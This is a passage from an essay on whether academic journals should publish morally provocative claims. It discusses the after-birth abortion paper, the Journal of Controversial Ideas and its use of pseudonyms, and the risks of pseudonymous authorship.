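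A new mother had no duty to read the paper. Nothing in it could or should have led her to kill her child, so the information was worthless to her. Anscombe's and Fantl's advice suits her, but not a philosopher who defends abortion by saying that a fetus isn't a person, since that philosopher needs to know whether her premise also permits infanticide. The paper was also useful to opponents of abortion, many of whom agreed that a newborn and a fetus have the same moral status and inferred that abortion is wrong. An editor who had rejected the paper as unspeakable would have deprived them of a good argument.

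Still, the paper added less than Savulescu suggests in defending it. Michael Tooley had drawn the same implication in 1972, and Singer had popularised it. Giubilini and Minerva mainly extended it to healthy babies whose families didn't want them. One of their examples was Down's syndrome, so people with Down's syndrome and their parents bore much of the harm from a fairly small advance.

Minerva later joined Singer and Jeff McMahan in founding the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, whose first issue appeared in 2021. It uses peer review like other journals but lets authors publish under a pseudonym, which might have allowed Bentham to publish his essay. In 2023 it published a pseudonymous defence of sex with animals, which caused an outcry. The article probably changed few readers' conduct, but it poses a problem for those who say such acts are wrong only because animals can't consent, since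 animals don't consent to slaughter either.

Publishing a claim in a specialist journal is usually a gentler way to give it a hearing than putting its author on a stage, because nobody has to attend and critics can take months to reply. This protection can fail, as the newspaper coverage in 2012 showed. Pseudonyms prevent readers from checking what an author stands to gain. A reader in 1977 who knew that Gabriel Matzneff had drafted the letter in *Le Monde*, and knew how he lived, would have had good reason to be more suspicious of it.
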